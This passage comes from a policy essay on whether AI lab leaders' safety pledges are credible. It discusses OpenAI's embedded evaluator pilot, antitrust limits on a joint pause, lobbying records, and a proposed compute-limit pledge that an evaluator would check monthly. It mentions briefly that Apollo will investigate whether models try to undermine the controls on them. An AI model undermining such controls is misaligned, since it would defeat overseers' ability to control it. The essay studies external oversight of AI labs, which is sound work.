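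OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within that run.

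This is valuable, but it falls short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

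OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits the company for choosing good partners when nobody was forcing it to. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord but plainly doesn't satisfy Altman's pledge. That seems right. A pilot is a sensible way to begin, but until Altman says when the fuller access will come, he has kept only part of his promise.

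### What competition law forbids

American antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to agree on a pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn an agreement to limit output without considering the reasons for it. A pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead explains that the risk depends on how the companies arrange it:

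| Arrangement | Legal risk | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each company decides for itself to pause | Low | There is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs tests and triggers pauses | Medium | One company's failed test still holds back the others |
| The companies formally agree to pause together | High | A court may treat it as a limit on output |
| A law orders all of them to stop at certain levels of capability | Very low | Obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

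Firm commitments, inspection and penalties for cheating make a pause trustworthy, but they are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement. Safety may not be a defense. The National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code makes public safety "paramount", once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that such competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. A court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but a company that lost could owe three times the damages.

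Even a public offer can raise antitrust concerns. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of using a call with investors to invite its only rival to collude. On the call, Valassis had described the terms on which it would stop competing for the rival's customers. A promise to slow down for safety has a very different purpose, but a cautious lawyer would notice that it resembles Valassis's offer.

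Altman claims that OpenAI needn't wait for an antitrust exemption. He is right about everything a company can do by itself, including admitting evaluators, publishing dangerous findings and delaying its own models. He would be wrong to extend the claim to a binding mutual pause. Antitrust law is therefore a decent excuse for leaders not having signed one, provided they are trying to change the law or get official guidance. Anthropic, for example, has asked regulators what safety coordination they would permit.

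### Lobbying as evidence of sincerity

Many people doubt that leaders who call for regulation want it. After Amodei's September essay, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic, Berkowitz reported. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that acting on Amodei's fears would conveniently crush his competition. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position does benefit the one in front. But self-interest doesn't show that a proposal is bad, and Amodei has asked for the government to have the power to block Anthropic's own training runs. A company's lobbying when a particular bill might pass is better evidence of whether its leader wants regulation.

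California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic AI risks, was one such test. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Musk supported it, which deserves credit. Anthropic asked for changes and got many of them. At its suggestion, legislators removed a provision that would have let the state's Attorney General sue over negligent safety practices before any catastrophe happened. Amodei then told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, called this waffling. The governor vetoed the bill.

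Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complains that OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits. This complaint is more serious because Altman had praised outside evaluation. Bores isn't neutral, since Leading the Future, a political fund that Brockman helped finance, set out in 2025 to keep him out of Congress. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but the donation makes it harder to take his signature on the accord as a sign that he wants binding rules. OpenAI generally responds that it prefers national standards to state ones, and ABC News reports that Altman welcomed a "federal framework". That preference is reasonable, but if the state proposals fail while Congress passes nothing, there will be no mandatory audits. Altman should therefore at least name a federal bill that would require them.

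Anthropic's leaked October draft of a bill, which would have overridden parts of state law, raises similar doubts. Amodei has admitted that the company could have handled it better. In November he wrote that a federal bill should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" for safety rules, and Mowshowitz quotes the passage with approval.

He may have changed his mind or responded to the criticism, and either would be welcome. The important question now is whether Anthropic's lobbyists push for the November principles when Democrats take control of Congress in January. Even that could be weak evidence of commitment. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any such law. A company gives up nothing by supporting a bill that can't become law, so Anthropic's conduct in the states, where bills do pass, is more informative.

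### Telling a costly commitment from a cheap one

A leader who doesn't intend to keep a promise may still make it for the goodwill. If the goodwill is worth $R$, outsiders have a probability $d$ of detecting a breach, and exposure would cost the company $F$, lying pays whenever

$$R > d\,F.$$

Suppose a company would gain $1 billion in goodwill from a false promise and lose $10 billion if it were caught. With a 5 percent chance of detection, the expected loss is only $500 million, so the public learns almost nothing from the promise. Above 10 percent, lying loses money on average. Outsiders should therefore ask whether a commitment changed what the company does, whether anyone would notice a breach, and how much a breach would cost the company. They should also ask whether the leader can cancel the commitment as soon as a rival pulls ahead, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

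| Commitment | Did it change conduct? | Could outsiders detect a breach? | Cost of a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July statement | No, it was a request | There is nothing to breach | None |
| White House accord | Somewhat | Partly, through the auditors | Embarrassment |
| Altman's promise of evaluators | Yes, but less than he promised | Yes, and critics noticed within days | Embarrassment |
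| Anthropic's evaluators | Yes | Yes, since METR can report redactions | A public rebuke from METR |
| Anthropic's delay | Probably | Only if evaluators can confirm when training starts | Unclear, since Amodei set the date himself |

By these tests, Anthropic's commitments are the best of the group, but a company could abandon any commitment in the table without serious consequences. Only a law or a contract with real penalties would impose them.

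### A pledge that rivals could check

Anthropic's June essay said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Here is a pledge that does so:

| Term | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Companies | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta |
| Limit | Each keeps its total computing power for training at or below its average over the previous six months |
| Start | When the same evaluator has access to the computing records of all five |
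| Length | Six months, renewable |
| Check | Once a month, the evaluator announces only whether each company has kept the limit |
| End | Any company may resume if the evaluator reports a breach, or if a developer outside the group overtakes it |

METR already works inside two of the five companies. The evaluator would publish only a yes or no, so companies wouldn't have to reveal the kind of secrets that Anthropic redacted.

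The earlier example of two firms shows why quick checks help. There, a firm that gave no weight to catastrophe expected 47.5 if both firms slowed, 76.5 if it raced alone and 40 if both raced. Suppose these payoffs build up evenly over six months and the evaluator catches a cheat after one month, when the other firm starts racing too. The cheat then gets

$$\tfrac{1}{6}(76.5) + \tfrac{5}{6}(40) \approx 46.1,$$

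which is slightly less than the 47.5 it would get by keeping the pledge. Monthly checks have removed the temptation even in a prisoner's dilemma. If detection took more than about five weeks, cheating would pay again. It would also pay if the evaluator missed more than about one cheat in twenty.

Leaders who care about catastrophe need much less policing. When each firm counted a catastrophe as a loss of 400, slowing made sense only if the firm was at least about 51 percent sure that its rival would slow too. With monthly checks, and with both firms ready to resume racing after a breach, a firm needs to be only 3 percent sure, because an honest firm that gets cheated loses only a month.

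The calculation fails if a month's head start could be decisive, as people fear it could be with self-improving AI. In that case the evaluator would need to monitor the computers continuously. A limit on computing power also doesn't stop companies from finding better algorithms, and a company could hide some training in a data centre that the evaluator didn't know about. To reduce the legal risk, the companies could submit the pledge to the Justice Department, which can say in advance whether it intends to sue. Its answer wouldn't bind the states or private plaintiffs.

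After taking legal advice on the wording, any of the four leaders could publish such an offer without waiting for the others. If the others refused, he would have far better evidence than he has now that he can't stop the race alone.
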